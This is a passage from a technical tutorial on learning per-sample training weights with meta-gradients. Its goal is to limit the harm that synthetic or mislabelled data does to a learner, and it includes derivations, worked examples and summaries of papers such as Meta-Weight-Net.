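# Learning sample weights with meta-gradients to limit the harm from synthetic training data

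## Why generated data can harm a learner, and what a sample weight does

A generated sample is a training example that a model produced rather than one recorded from the world. It can be a page of machine-written text, a synthetic photograph, a label that one network attached to a real image, or a robot's next position as predicted by a learned simulator. Developers train on very large numbers of these samples, with results that range from big savings to complete failure. Meta-gradient sample weighting is a family of methods that aims to keep the savings and avoid the failures. These methods give each sample a number, the sample weight, and learn the weights by measuring how well the model in training (the learner) does on real data after it has trained on the weighted samples. The meta-gradient is the derivative of this measurement with respect to the weights.

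### Training on an average

A learner is a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$, often billions of them. For each training sample $i$, a loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ measures how far the learner's output lies from the target, for instance how little probability a language model gave to the word that actually came next. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over $N$ samples,

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\theta),$$

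by gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$ points in the direction in which sample $i$'s loss rises fastest, so the training program takes a small step the opposite way,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\ell_i(\theta),$$

with $\alpha$ the step size, and repeats. (In practice each step uses a small random batch and not the whole set.) Every sample enters with the same factor $1/N$, whether it is a careful measurement or a machine's bad guess.

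People add generated samples when real ones are scarce or too expensive. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, a survey of how developers select, augment and reweight training data, cites evidence that the exhaustion of public datasets will hold back large models. Developers already fill the gap with generated data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, reports about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic training data (a token is a word or a piece of one). All but the smallest model trained on 15 to 22 trillion tokens in total. Much of the synthetic data is material the web hardly contains, such as written-out reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, experience is scarce because every real step takes time and computation. A learned model of the environment can supply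 imagined steps instead. The constraint then becomes quality rather than supply. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, point out that synthetic data is unlimited in quantity but can be biased, redundant or poor.

### How a generator's errors reach the learner

Linear regression gives a simple example of the harm. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, consider real labels that follow one linear rule, $\beta_{\text{real}}$, and synthetic labels that follow a slightly different one, $\beta_{\text{gen}}$, on the same kind of inputs. If $\delta=\beta_{\text{gen}}-\beta_{\text{real}}$ is the generator's error and $p$ is the synthetic share of the data, the average loss over the mixture has its minimum at $\beta_{\text{real}}+p\,\delta$, so the learner ends up a fraction $p$ of the way from the real rule to the synthetic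 one. Its excess error on real data is of order $p^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. As long as $p$ stays fixed, adding more data does not remove this error, because the learner only converges more precisely on the wrong rule. Training on all the synthetic data first and on real data alone afterwards removes this lower limit on the error. Li and Zou conclude that whether synthetic data helps or harms depends on its quality and on how training uses it.

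*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) describes a severe case of harm from synthetic data in Model-Based Policy Optimization, a widely used 2019 algorithm that trains on both real transitions and ones imagined by a learned model. A transition is one step of experience: a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In the task humanoid-stand, a simulated human figure has to stand, and the environment pays rewards between 0 and 1. The model had to predict the next state and the reward together, and a mismatch in scale between the two weakened its learning of the reward, so it predicted rewards close to zero where the real ones were much higher. Imagined transitions dominated the batches that trained the critic, the network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. The critic's estimates therefore fell, and the policy, which relies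 on them to choose actions, never got better than a random one. Rescaling the model's targets corrected the reward predictions, and the policy began to improve. This is good evidence for the explanation, though it comes from only three training runs on one task.

With text, the damage is milder and harder to see. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand language models on web text, machine-written "textbooks", machine-rephrased web pages and mixtures of these, then measured each model's loss on separate, mostly human-written text. Models with a billion parameters did notably worse on textbooks alone than on web text alone. They also did worse when textbooks made up two thirds of the mixture, but better when textbooks made up one third and training had passed about 20 billion tokens. Generated textbooks can do harm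 even if every sentence in them is true, because they can leave things out. Kang and colleagues found higher loss on some words that are common in the test texts but rare or absent in the training data. Missing words explain only part of the results, since web text had the widest vocabulary and still did not give the best results.

### A weight for every sample

The average loss has an obvious generalisation. Give sample $i$ its own non-negative factor $w_i$ and minimise the weighted loss

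$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta,w)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta),\qquad w_i\ge 0.$$

Setting every $w_i$ to $1/N$ gives ordinary training. A weight of zero deletes the sample, and doubling a weight has the same effect on the loss as adding a second copy of the sample. A negative weight would push the learner to increase its loss on the sample without limit. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, rule out negative weights because they tend to make training unstable. Many methods also rescale the weights in each batch to sum to one, so that the weights change each sample's relative influence but not the overall step size.

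In the regression example, suppose every synthetic sample gets $v$ times the weight of a real one. The effective synthetic share changes from $p$ to $pv/(pv+1-p)$. Choosing $v<1$ lowers the error floor, but only $v=0$ removes it. When all the generated samples are wrong in the same way, weighting can only reduce the influence of the whole source. Individual weights become useful when the generated data contains both good and bad samples.

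Something then has to decide which samples are the good ones, and the training loss cannot do it alone. Ren and colleagues give the reason. If some labels are wrong, a high loss suggests a wrong label, and the sample should count for less. If some classes are rare, a high loss suggests a rare class, and the sample should count for more. A dataset with both faults calls for both rules at once. The problem has no definite answer until someone says what good performance means, and the held-out real set does that. It is a small collection of $M$ trusted real samples, with $M$ usually far below $N$, on which the learner's loss is a plain average:

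$$L_{\text{real}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell_j^{\text{real}}(\theta).$$

Papers also call the held-out set the validation, meta, clean or target set. It can be very small. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) used ten images per class in one set of experiments. "Held-out" is slightly loose, because the learner may also train on these samples. Ren and colleagues let the trusted samples belong to the training data, and *Learning to Reweight Imaginary Transitions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) draws them from the same store of real experience that the learner trains on. The samples do have to represent the situation in which the learner will perform, because the weights are optimised for whatever situation the samples represent.

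### Why a fixed rule falls short

Discarding all generated data is the simplest alternative to learning sample weights, but it can make training much slower. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone five to ten times faster at the larger data budgets.

Another rule is to keep generated data at a fixed share of the training data. For rephrased text, the good share settled around 30 percent, but it varied with the type of data, the size of the model and the training budget, and small trials can be a poor guide to it. *K2-Horizon* compared three data mixtures and found that the one that did best with 1.5-billion-parameter models was, by its scaling predictions, the worst of the three at 32 billion.

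A fixed share also treats everything from one source alike. In *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act over many turns, in tasks such as negotiating a car sale or shopping on a simulated website. Across 14 combinations of task, model, training algorithm and data size, adding synthetic dialogues without weights raised the average reward in five and lowered it in eight, though some of the differences were within the noise. They then learned a weight for each dialogue. Some synthetic dialogues gained weight and some real ones lost it, so any rule based on source alone would have misjudged some of each. They also tried learning just one weight for all the real dialogues and one for all the synthetic ones, using the same criterion and held-out data. This is about as fair a test as a share-based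 rule could get, and weights for individual dialogues still did better in five of six settings, though in one of those five the margin was very small.

The effect of synthetic data also depends on when it is used. Huang and colleagues observe that while a value function is still very inaccurate, even imagined transitions with fairly large errors can improve it. The same transitions may do harm later, once the value function is more accurate than they are. The regression result is consistent with this, since synthetic data did no lasting damage if it came first. A fixed rule set before training will therefore be wrong for part of the run.

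*K2-Horizon* makes a serious case against strict filtering, and deliberately left most of its synthetic data unchecked. It views each token in a document as a label, so a line such as "2+2=5" is one wrong label among thousands of sound ones, and strict filtering would discard them all to remove it. It removed only defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as text stuck in a loop. It also reports that new and diverse data helped more than tuning the mixture, where the predicted gap between the best and worst candidates at 32 billion parameters was about two points. The argument concerns discarding whole documents, but it also bears on weighting. If errors are spread thinly across all the samples, sample weights can do little to separate good data from bad. Weights should help most where errors are concentrated in some samples, as they seem to be in the dialogues of Verma and colleagues.

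### The bilevel problem

Most recent methods do not store a separate weight for each sample. They compute it with a weight network, a model with its own parameters $\phi$ that takes in features of a sample $x_i$ and puts out a weight $w_\phi(x_i)$. The task is then to find

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\;L_{\text{real}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big),\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_\phi(x_i)\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

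The goal is to choose the weighting rule that gives a fully trained learner the lowest possible loss on real data. This is a bilevel problem, in which an inner optimisation trains the learner on weighted data and an outer one chooses the weights. The real loss does not contain $\phi$, so the weights affect it only through the trained learner.

Suppose the learner is a single number $\theta$, trained with squared error on three generated samples, 9.8, 10.1 and 4, and the held-out real values average 10. The solution to the inner problem, $\theta^*$, is then the weighted average of the samples. Equal weights give 7.97, which misses the real average by about 2. Dropping the 4 and weighting the other two equally gives 9.95. But a weight of 60/61 on the 10.1 and 1/61 on the 4 gives exactly 10, even though it discards the 9.8, which is an accurate sample. The outer problem evaluates the weights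 together, by the $\theta^*$ they produce, so a high weight doesn't show that a sample is accurate. There is also some risk that the weights will overfit a small held-out set.

For a neural network, no formula gives $\theta^*(\phi)$, so each change in $\phi$ requires training the learner again. Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, call direct optimisation intractable for this reason. The 7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* took 1.1 million steps in its main training phase, so trying a thousand settings of $\phi$ on it would take more than a billion steps. Practical methods instead judge $\phi$ by the real loss after one or a few learner updates, and adjust the sample weights and the learner in the same loop.

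This line of work began in image recognition, where Ren and colleagues computed a new weight for every sample in each batch to cope with wrong labels and rare classes. A year later, Shu and colleagues replaced the separate weights with a small network that turns a sample's loss into its weight. Huang and colleagues applied the idea to imagined transitions in 2021. Calian and colleagues applied it to the training text of language models in 2025, but they took their held-out data from the same corpora as the training data, so their experiments are more about learning faster from ordinary web text than about correcting for flaws in synthetic text. In 2026, Verma and colleagues weighted real and synthetic dialogues together, and Du and colleagues found that the plain form of the method often gave disappointing results on synthetic images. With raw images as the input to the weight network, average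 accuracy over their benchmarks was 68.2 percent, compared with 68.3 percent for training without weights.

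## How the loss after an update tells each sample's weight to rise or fall

If we judge the weights by the loss on real data after the learner's next update, rather than after a full training run, the derivative of that loss with respect to each weight has a short formula.

### Differentiating one update

Write $g_i(\theta)=\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$ for the training gradient of sample $i$, and $\gamma(\theta)=\nabla L_{\text{real}}(\theta)$ for the gradient of the loss on the held-out real set. The learner takes a trial step on a batch of weighted samples,

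$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\sum_i w_i\,g_i(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size (the $\alpha$ of ordinary training above). The post-update loss $L_{\text{real}}(\theta')$ depends on the weights only through $\theta'$. Raise $w_i$ a little and leave the other weights alone: $\theta'$ moves in the direction $-g_i$, by $\eta$ times the length of $g_i$ for each unit of weight. The chain rule then gives

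$$\frac{dL_{\text{real}}(\theta')}{dw_i}=\gamma(\theta')\cdot\frac{d\theta'}{dw_i}=-\eta\;\gamma(\theta')\cdot g_i(\theta).$$

The dot product $\gamma\cdot g_i$ is the gradient alignment of sample $i$. If it is positive, a small step that lowers the loss on the sample also lowers the loss on real data. The derivative is then negative, so more weight on the sample lowers the post-update loss, and gradient descent on the weights raises $w_i$. If the alignment is negative, learning from the sample raises the loss on real data, and $w_i$ falls. A sample whose gradient is perpendicular to $\gamma$ leaves the real loss unchanged to first order, so its weight does not change. The gradient's length also matters, because a unit of weight on a sample with a large gradient moves the learner further.

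The formula uses $g_i$ from before the trial step and $\gamma$ from after it. In *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) expand the formula around $\theta$ and find that taking both gradients at $\theta$ changes the result only by a term of order $\eta^2$, which is small compared with the derivative. Because the formula has a factor of $\eta$ in front, halving the learner's step size makes every weight move about half as far, so Zhang and colleagues set the step size for the weights in inverse proportion to $\eta$.

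Huang and colleagues instead aim to minimise the harm from a batch of imagined transitions, measured as the change in the real loss, $L_{\text{real}}(\theta')-L_{\text{real}}(\theta)$. The second term is fixed before the update and does not depend on the sample weights, so minimising the change is equivalent to minimising the post-update loss.

The training loss and the real loss can be of different kinds, because any differentiable function of $\theta$ can supply $\gamma$. Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, wanted image classifiers that withstand small malicious changes to a picture, so they computed the held-out loss on pictures altered in that way. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MetaOPD*, used two quite different losses. They trained a small language model, the student, on answers it had generated itself. The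 training loss compares the probability the student assigns to each token with the probability assigned by a larger teacher model, and each token has its own weight. The outer loss is low when the student assigns high probability to reference solutions of mathematics problems.

### Two samples worked by hand

In a simple example, the learner has one parameter, now at $\theta=0$. The loss on sample $i$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x_i)^2$ and the real loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, so the best value for real data is 1. The two generated samples are $x=1.2$, which is slightly too high, and $x=-1$, which is badly wrong. Each has weight 0.5, and $\eta=0.1$.

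The training gradients are $\theta-x_i$, that is, $-1.2$ and $1$. The trial update gives

$$\theta'=0-0.1\,\big(0.5\times(-1.2)+0.5\times 1\big)=0.01,$$

so the two samples almost cancel. At $\theta'$ the real gradient is $0.01-1=-0.99$. The derivatives with respect to the two weights are

$$-0.1\times(-0.99)\times(-1.2)=-0.1188,\qquad -0.1\times(-0.99)\times 1=+0.099.$$

A descent step of size 1 on the weights subtracts these numbers and leaves about 0.619 for the good sample and 0.401 for the bad one. Updating again from $\theta=0$ with the new weights gives $\theta=0.034$, where the real loss is 0.466, compared with 0.490 after an update with equal weights and 0.5 before any update. The improvement is modest because one step moves the weights only part of the way toward 1 for the good sample and 0 for the bad one. With those weights, the same update would have reduced the real loss to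 0.387.

### What makes gradients align

With one parameter, two gradients can only agree or disagree in sign. In a neural network the alignment is a sum over all the parameters, and Ren and colleagues show what it consists of. In a fully connected layer, a sample's gradient is the product of two things: the inputs that reach the layer, $z_i$, and the error signal at the layer's output, $\delta_i$. The dot product between the gradients of a generated sample $i$ and a real sample $j$ therefore splits into two factors,

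$$(z_i\cdot z_j)\,(\delta_i\cdot\delta_j),$$

which one adds up over the layers and averages over the real samples. The first factor is large when the two samples look alike to the layer. The second is positive when both errors call for the same change in its output.

Suppose a generated picture of a dog is labeled "cat". Its inputs resemble those of real dogs, but its error signal opposes theirs, so the product is negative and the weight falls. If a picture has little in common with anything in the held-out set, the first factor is small whether the label is right or wrong, so even an accurate sample of something missing from that set gains hardly any weight.

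Zhang and colleagues analyze a case where alignment separates right labels from wrong ones perfectly. The two classes have labels $+1$ and $-1$, the loss is the squared error, and the learner initially outputs zero for every input. The error on each sample is then minus its label, and the alignment between samples $i$ and $j$ is $y_i\,y_j\,K(x_i,x_j)$, where $K$ is the dot product of the gradients of the learner's output on the two inputs. If $K$ is positive within a class and negative between classes, sample $i$'s alignment with every real sample $j$ is positive when $i$'s label is correct and negative when it is flipped. For very wide networks and suitable step sizes, they prove that early in training the weights of all correctly labelled samples reach 1 and those of all mislabelled samples reach 0. The assumption about $K$ is strong, though they also prove a version in which $K$ only has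 to lie above or below some constant. The separation also requires the loss on the real set to be well above zero, since $\gamma$ shrinks as the learner fits that set.

### The full training loop

When a weight network computes the weights, the chain rule has one more factor:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{real}}(\theta')}{d\phi}=-\eta\sum_i\big(\gamma(\theta')\cdot g_i(\theta)\big)\,\frac{dw_\phi(x_i)}{d\phi}.$$

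Shu and colleagues interpret this as a sum of the samples' contributions to the change in $\phi$. Each sample contributes the direction that would raise its own weight, multiplied by its alignment, so a misaligned sample contributes a change that would lower its weight. The weights no longer move independently. If the two samples in the example had identical features, the network would have to give them the same weight, and their derivatives would add up to $-0.1188+0.099=-0.0198$. Both weights, including the harmful sample's, would rise slightly.

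The features, such as a sample's loss, often depend on $\theta$. The program has to compute them first and then treat them as constants, so that a sample's training gradient is $w_i\,g_i$, with no extra term for the effect of $\theta$ on the weight. This step is easy to get wrong in code.

One pass through the loop then goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training samples and a batch from the held-out real set.
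2. Compute the trial parameters $\theta'$ with the current weights, and keep the computation that links $\theta'$ to $\phi$.
3. Compute the real loss at $\theta'$, differentiate it back to $\phi$, and take a descent step on $\phi$.
4. Discard $\theta'$ and return to $\theta$.
5. Compute new weights for the same training batch with the new $\phi$, and take the real update from $\theta$ with them.

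Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Meta Update Strategy for Noise-Robust Deep Learning*, call the three updates Virtual-Train, Meta-Train and Actual-Train. In their measurements, the backward pass of Meta-Train took more than 80 percent of the computing time. The loop drops the trial parameters because they came from the old sample weights. If the learner kept them and also took the real step, it would train on every batch twice, once with the old weights.

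Language models usually train with AdamW rather than the plain step assumed so far. AdamW scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, and the training program often shortens very long gradients too. Wang and colleagues differentiate through both operations. The formula keeps its shape, but $\eta\gamma$ is replaced by a vector $d$, which is the real gradient passed back through the optimiser's scaling and shortening. Parameters whose steps respond more strongly to the gradient therefore count for more in the alignment. Training with AdamW but weighting samples by the plain dot product would fit the weights to an update that the learner never takes. The trial step must also leave the optimiser's stored averages unchanged, so that the real step can start from the original ones.

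In this loop the real data affect the learner only through the weights, unless they are also in the training data. Training on the real samples directly might therefore help the learner just as much. Wang and colleagues tested this with a student of 1.7 billion parameters. Learned token weights raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 25.1 to 27.3 percent. When they instead left the tokens unweighted and added the loss on the reference solutions to the student's own training loss, the average score fell at all three strengths they tried for the added loss. So direct training on the same solutions, at least in the forms they tested, did not produce the gain. Random token weights left the loss on the reference solutions close to its value under equal weights.

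### Starting every weight at zero

Ren and colleagues use neither a weight network nor any memory of earlier weights. For each new batch they start with all weights at zero. The trial update then goes nowhere, and $\theta'=\theta$, but it still has a derivative with respect to each weight, and this derivative is exactly $-\eta\,\gamma(\theta)\cdot g_i(\theta)$. They take one descent step on the weights, set the negative ones to zero, and divide by the sum:

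$$w_i=\frac{\max\big(\gamma\cdot g_i,\,0\big)}{\sum_j\max\big(\gamma\cdot g_j,\,0\big)}.$$

If no sample in the batch has positive alignment, all the weights stay at zero and the learner skips the batch. The step size for the weights cancels in the division, so it doesn't need tuning. In the two-sample example, this rule gives the good sample a weight of 1 and the bad one a weight of 0, and one update brings the real loss to 0.387.

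The drawback is that each weight depends on a single comparison between one batch and one draw of real samples. Shu and colleagues suspect that this makes the weights unstable from step to step, and give it as a reason for using a network. Zhang and colleagues study a version between the two, which stores a weight for every training sample. Each weight starts at ½, changes by one descent step at a time and is kept between 0 and 1.

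Ren and colleagues also offer a guarantee that the real loss never rises if the learner's step size is small enough and every step uses the whole held-out set. However, their proof bounds the squared length of a sum of vectors by the sum of their squared lengths, which is false when the vectors point the same way. The argument can be repaired, but the largest safe step size must then be divided by the batch size. The proof also omits the step of dividing the weights by their sum, which matters to the result.

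Ren and colleagues' experiments used real photographs with wrong labels, which are similar to bad machine-made labels. In the first test they randomly changed 40 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and kept 1,000 clean images aside. Ordinary training reached 68.0 percent accuracy, or 78.7 with further training on the clean images. The learned weights reached 86.9. Random weights, drawn anew from a bell curve with the negative half set to zero, reached 86.1 percent without any clean images, so nearly all of the gain in this test could be had without a meta-gradient. They suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser that keeps the network from memorising wrong labels.

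The second test is better evidence because all the wrong labels named the same class, and random weights cannot correct an error that always favours one class. Such errors occur when annotators overlook objects and label them "background". On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, random weights scored 36.6 percent and ordinary training 37.8. The learned weights scored 59.3 with ten clean images per class. The best competitor, which modelled the label errors explicitly and then trained further on the same clean images, reached 55.8. On CIFAR-10 the margin was smaller, 86.7 against 86.0. Partway through training, the method gave most of the mislabelled images a weight of zero. Using a clean set of only 15 images in total lowered its accuracy by about two points. The second test is also more relevant to generated data, because a generator's mistakes are more likely to be skewed in one direction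 than evenly scattered.

A student project, *Reimplementation of Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Patil, Boardley and colleagues, 2024), has since repeated the basic result for rare classes. One class made up 50 to 90 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the learned weights beat ordinary training at every percentage tested.

### When the weights share a fixed total

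Ren and colleagues divide by the sum after they have computed the derivative. Du and colleagues put the division inside the trial update, so the derivative passes through it and the rule changes. Let $S=\sum_k w_k$ and let $p_i=w_i/S$ be the share of sample $i$. The trial update is $\theta'=\theta-\eta\sum_k p_k\,g_k$. Raising $w_i$ now does two things. It increases the share of sample $i$, at the rate $(1-p_i)/S$, and it reduces the share of every other sample $k$, at the rate $p_k/S$. With $a_i=\gamma(\theta')\cdot g_i(\theta)$ for the alignment, the terms collect into

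$$\frac{dL_{\text{real}}(\theta')}{dw_i}=-\frac{\eta}{S}\,\big(a_i-\bar a\big),\qquad \bar a=\sum_k p_k\,a_k.$$

A weight rises only if the alignment of its sample exceeds the weighted average of the batch. To be helpful is no longer enough.

Suppose the example, still at $\theta=0$, gains a third sample, $x=3$, with weight 0.5, and the other two have weight 0.25 each. The trial update gives $\theta'=0.155$ and a real gradient of $-0.845$. The alignments are 1.01 for the sample at 1.2, $-0.85$ for the one at $-1$, and 2.54 for the one at 3, with a weighted average of 1.31. The sample at 1.2 loses weight because its alignment is below this average, although the unnormalised formula would have raised its weight from the same starting weights. If every sample in a batch is harmful, unnormalised weights would all fall, and the rule of Ren and colleagues would skip the batch. But normalised weights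 must add up to one, so the least harmful samples gain weight and the learner still takes a full step.

The effect of normalisation also depends on which samples share the total. Wang and colleagues keep the average token weight at one within each answer the student generates. Their derivative has the same form, with the weighted average taken over that answer. The network can move weight from one token to another, but it can't reduce the influence of an answer that is bad throughout. Du and colleagues avoid this limit by normalising over the whole batch. But every sample that gains weight also raises the average that the others must exceed to gain weight, so the weights tend to concentrate on a few samples.

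### Useful now, accurate or not

The samples at 3 and at $-1$ are equally inaccurate, since both miss the real value of 1 by 2. But at $\theta=0$, the rule of Ren and colleagues gives the sample at 3 a share of 0.71, the one at 1.2 a share of 0.29 and the one at $-1$ nothing, because $\theta$ has to increase and the sample at 3 pushes it up the most. If the loop repeats with the same three samples in each batch, $\theta$ passes the real value on the fifth update. Without the sample at 3 it takes eighteen updates, so including this inaccurate sample makes learning more than three times as fast.

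After those five updates $\theta$ is 1.076, and the real gradient has changed sign. The samples at 3 and 1.2 both pull $\theta$ up, which now does harm, so their weights drop to zero, even though the sample at 1.2 is the most accurate of the three. The sample at $-1$ gets all the weight because it is the only one that pulls $\theta$ down. The samples haven't changed since the start, so a weight must measure how useful a sample is to this learner at this moment, rather than how accurate it is.

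The next update also shows that the guarantee can fail when the weights are divided by their sum. The alignment is small now that the learner is close to its goal, but the division turns it into a weight of 1. The learner takes a full step and overshoots to 0.869, which raises the real loss from 0.003 to 0.009. With the undivided weights used in the proof, it would have moved only to 1.065, and the loss would have fallen.

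Real networks show similar reversals, even when the data is accurate. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to list the features of various animals and plants. It learned the broad distinctions first. While it was learning to tell animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it with "sparrow", but later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, "dog" made it worse on "sparrow". Retraining without a given example gave the same pattern, and removing an example for only a short stretch of training did the most damage when its measured influence was greatest. They measured influence by how the losses on two examples vary together across slightly altered copies of the network, so their result doesn't test the one-step formula. It suggests, though, that weights may need to change during training even if the data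 is flawless.

The one-step derivative can follow such reversals because the loop recomputes it for every batch, but it doesn't account for what happens after the next update. Wang and colleagues caution that it describes a local effect and doesn't guarantee improvement over a longer run. A batch's influence also depends on when it appears in training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) found that, in a language model with 410 million parameters, batches from the very start of training had much more influence on the final model than those from the early-to-middle part. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) therefore differentiates through whole segments of training instead of a single step.

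## The weight network: what it sees and what it outputs

A sample's usefulness changes as the learner trains, so its weight has to change too. If each sample has its own stored weight, that weight changes only when the training program draws the sample. This may happen a few dozen times in a run, or only once if the learner makes a single pass over its data. A weight network computes every weight from the same parameters $\phi$, so updating $\phi$ on one batch also changes the weights of samples outside it.

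### Pooling evidence from similar samples

Samples with identical features share one weight, and their derivatives add up, so the weight rises if those samples help on balance. One sample's alignment is noisy, but a sum over many samples and batches is steadier. Du and colleagues note that when each sample has its own weight, an estimate from a single sample can have high variance and gives little information about other samples.

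Shu and colleagues tracked how much the weights of ten mislabelled images changed from one pass over the data to the next. The weights settled with a weight network but kept fluctuating with the method of Ren and colleagues. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network, because Ren and colleagues' method also restarts every weight from zero in each batch.

The network can also weight samples it was not trained on, which matters when the generator keeps producing new ones. A learned model of an environment, for example, supplies new imagined transitions throughout training, and a stored weight for one of them might be updated only once before the transition is gone. Ren and colleagues' rule can also weight a new sample, but only by computing another meta-gradient, whereas a trained network needs one forward pass. Calian and colleagues use their trained network to score an oversized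 batch of text, then discard the lowest-scoring part. Using a network on new samples assumes that they resemble the old ones, and Du, Li and Yang (2026), in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, found that weight networks with the usual training objective generalise poorly to unseen data.

The price of pooling is that a network can separate good samples from bad ones only as well as its inputs do.

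### Meta-Weight-Net

The best-known weight network is also one of the smallest. Shu and colleagues' Meta-Weight-Net takes in one number, the sample's current training loss $\ell_i$, and passes it through a layer of 100 simple units:

$$w_i=\sigma\Big(c+\sum_{k=1}^{100}u_k\max(0,\;a_k\ell_i+b_k)\Big),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network's 301 parameters can produce almost any continuous curve from loss to weight. Researchers used to choose that curve by hand. Focal loss, a rule from object detection, gives more weight to samples with a high loss, and self-paced learning gives them less. *CMW-Net* (2022) describes many of these rules as special cases of Meta-Weight-Net and presents a successor that also takes the class into account.

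The curve that the network learned depended on what was wrong with the data, which nobody had to specify in advance. The weight rose with the loss when the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, but fell as the loss increased when 40 percent of the labels were random. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs from shopping sites with labels taken from the sellers' text, the weight first rose and then fell as the loss increased. Moderately hard images therefore counted most, and images with a very high loss, many of them probably mislabelled, counted for less.

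With 40 percent random labels, Meta-Weight-Net reached 89.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 67.7 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 86.9 and 60.8 percent for Ren and colleagues' method. On clean labels, it scored about one point lower than ordinary training. On Clothing1M, it scored 73.7 percent, well above the 68.9 percent of ordinary training but barely above the best competitor's 73.5 percent.

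The weight network did less well on skewed errors. When 40 percent of the labels were switched to one of two particular other classes, a rival method called GLC beat it by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on CIFAR-100. GLC estimates how often each class gets mistaken for another and corrects the loss accordingly. Skewed errors are likely in generated data, and if a generator repeats the same mistake, modelling that mistake may work better than weighting the samples.

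### What the output does to the learner's step

The last layer of a weight network produces a score $s_i$, which can be any real number, and an output function turns it into a non-negative weight. The choice of function determines whether the network can change the learner's step size. As an example, suppose a batch of four samples has scores 2, 0, −1 and −3. The last two columns of the table give the total weight as a multiple of the total in ordinary training, first for these scores and then after subtracting 2 from every score.

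| Output function | Weights | Total weight | Total after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.88, 0.50, 0.27, 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Softplus, $\ln(1+e^{s})$ | 2.13, 0.69, 0.31, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Softmax over the batch | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04, 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid divided by the sum | 0.52, 0.29, 0.16, 0.03 | 1 | 1 |

Using plain sigmoid weights is roughly equivalent to multiplying the learner's step size by 0.42. The sigmoid can only slow the learner down, but softplus has no upper limit, so it can also speed the learner up, possibly enough to make training unstable. Ren and colleagues divide the weights by their sum partly to prevent such changes, since they suspect that looking only one step ahead makes the meta-gradient favor step sizes that are too small.

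The sigmoid's slope is $w(1-w)$, which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but about 0.01 at a weight of 0.01. A weight that has fallen to 0.01 therefore responds about 25 times more slowly to new evidence than a weight of 0.5, and may take a long time to recover.

The softmax, $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$, makes the weights in a batch sum to 1. Calian and colleagues chose it to keep the learner's gradient at a similar size from batch to batch, and Verma and colleagues apply it to the real and synthetic dialogues in each batch. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, and a difference of 5 makes one weight about 148 times another.

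Dividing sigmoid weights by their sum also fixes the total, but each sample's share still depends on the general level of the scores. When every score in the example falls by 2, the top sample's share grows from 0.52 to 0.74, although the gaps between scores don't change. For very negative scores the sigmoid is almost equal to $e^{s}$, so the shares approach those of a softmax. A general fall in the raw weights can therefore concentrate most of the batch's weight on a few samples.

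It is debatable whether the total weight should be free to vary. In *Balancing Knowledge Distillation for Imbalance Learning with Bilevel Optimization*, Nguyen, Phan and Ta (2026) trained small image classifiers on both the dataset's own labels and the predictions of a larger network, and gave each image a separate weight for each kind of label. They deliberately did not make the two weights sum to one, arguing that both should be able to fall together when an image belongs to a common class that the small network already handles well. The concern with a free total is that it can make the step size unstable. This concern is greatest for plain gradient descent, since AdamW mostly cancels out the effect of a lasting change in the total weight.

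Wang and colleagues allow the narrowest range of weights. They compute $1+0.25\tanh(s_i-\bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the average score within the student's answer and $\tanh$ keeps the second term between −0.25 and 0.25, and then rescale the weights to average one. The last layer starts at zero, so training begins with equal weights. No token's weight can exceed five thirds of another's in the same answer. The network therefore can't reduce a bad token's weight to near zero, but this range was enough for the two-point gain on mathematics problems.

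Published descriptions don't always make clear which form a method uses. Shu and colleagues' equations use plain sigmoid weights and average over the batch, but the code in their appendix divides the weights by their sum. An implementation of Meta-Weight-Net based on the equations therefore has a different step size from the appendix code, and raising one sample's weight does not lower the others'.

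### Equal loss, opposite value

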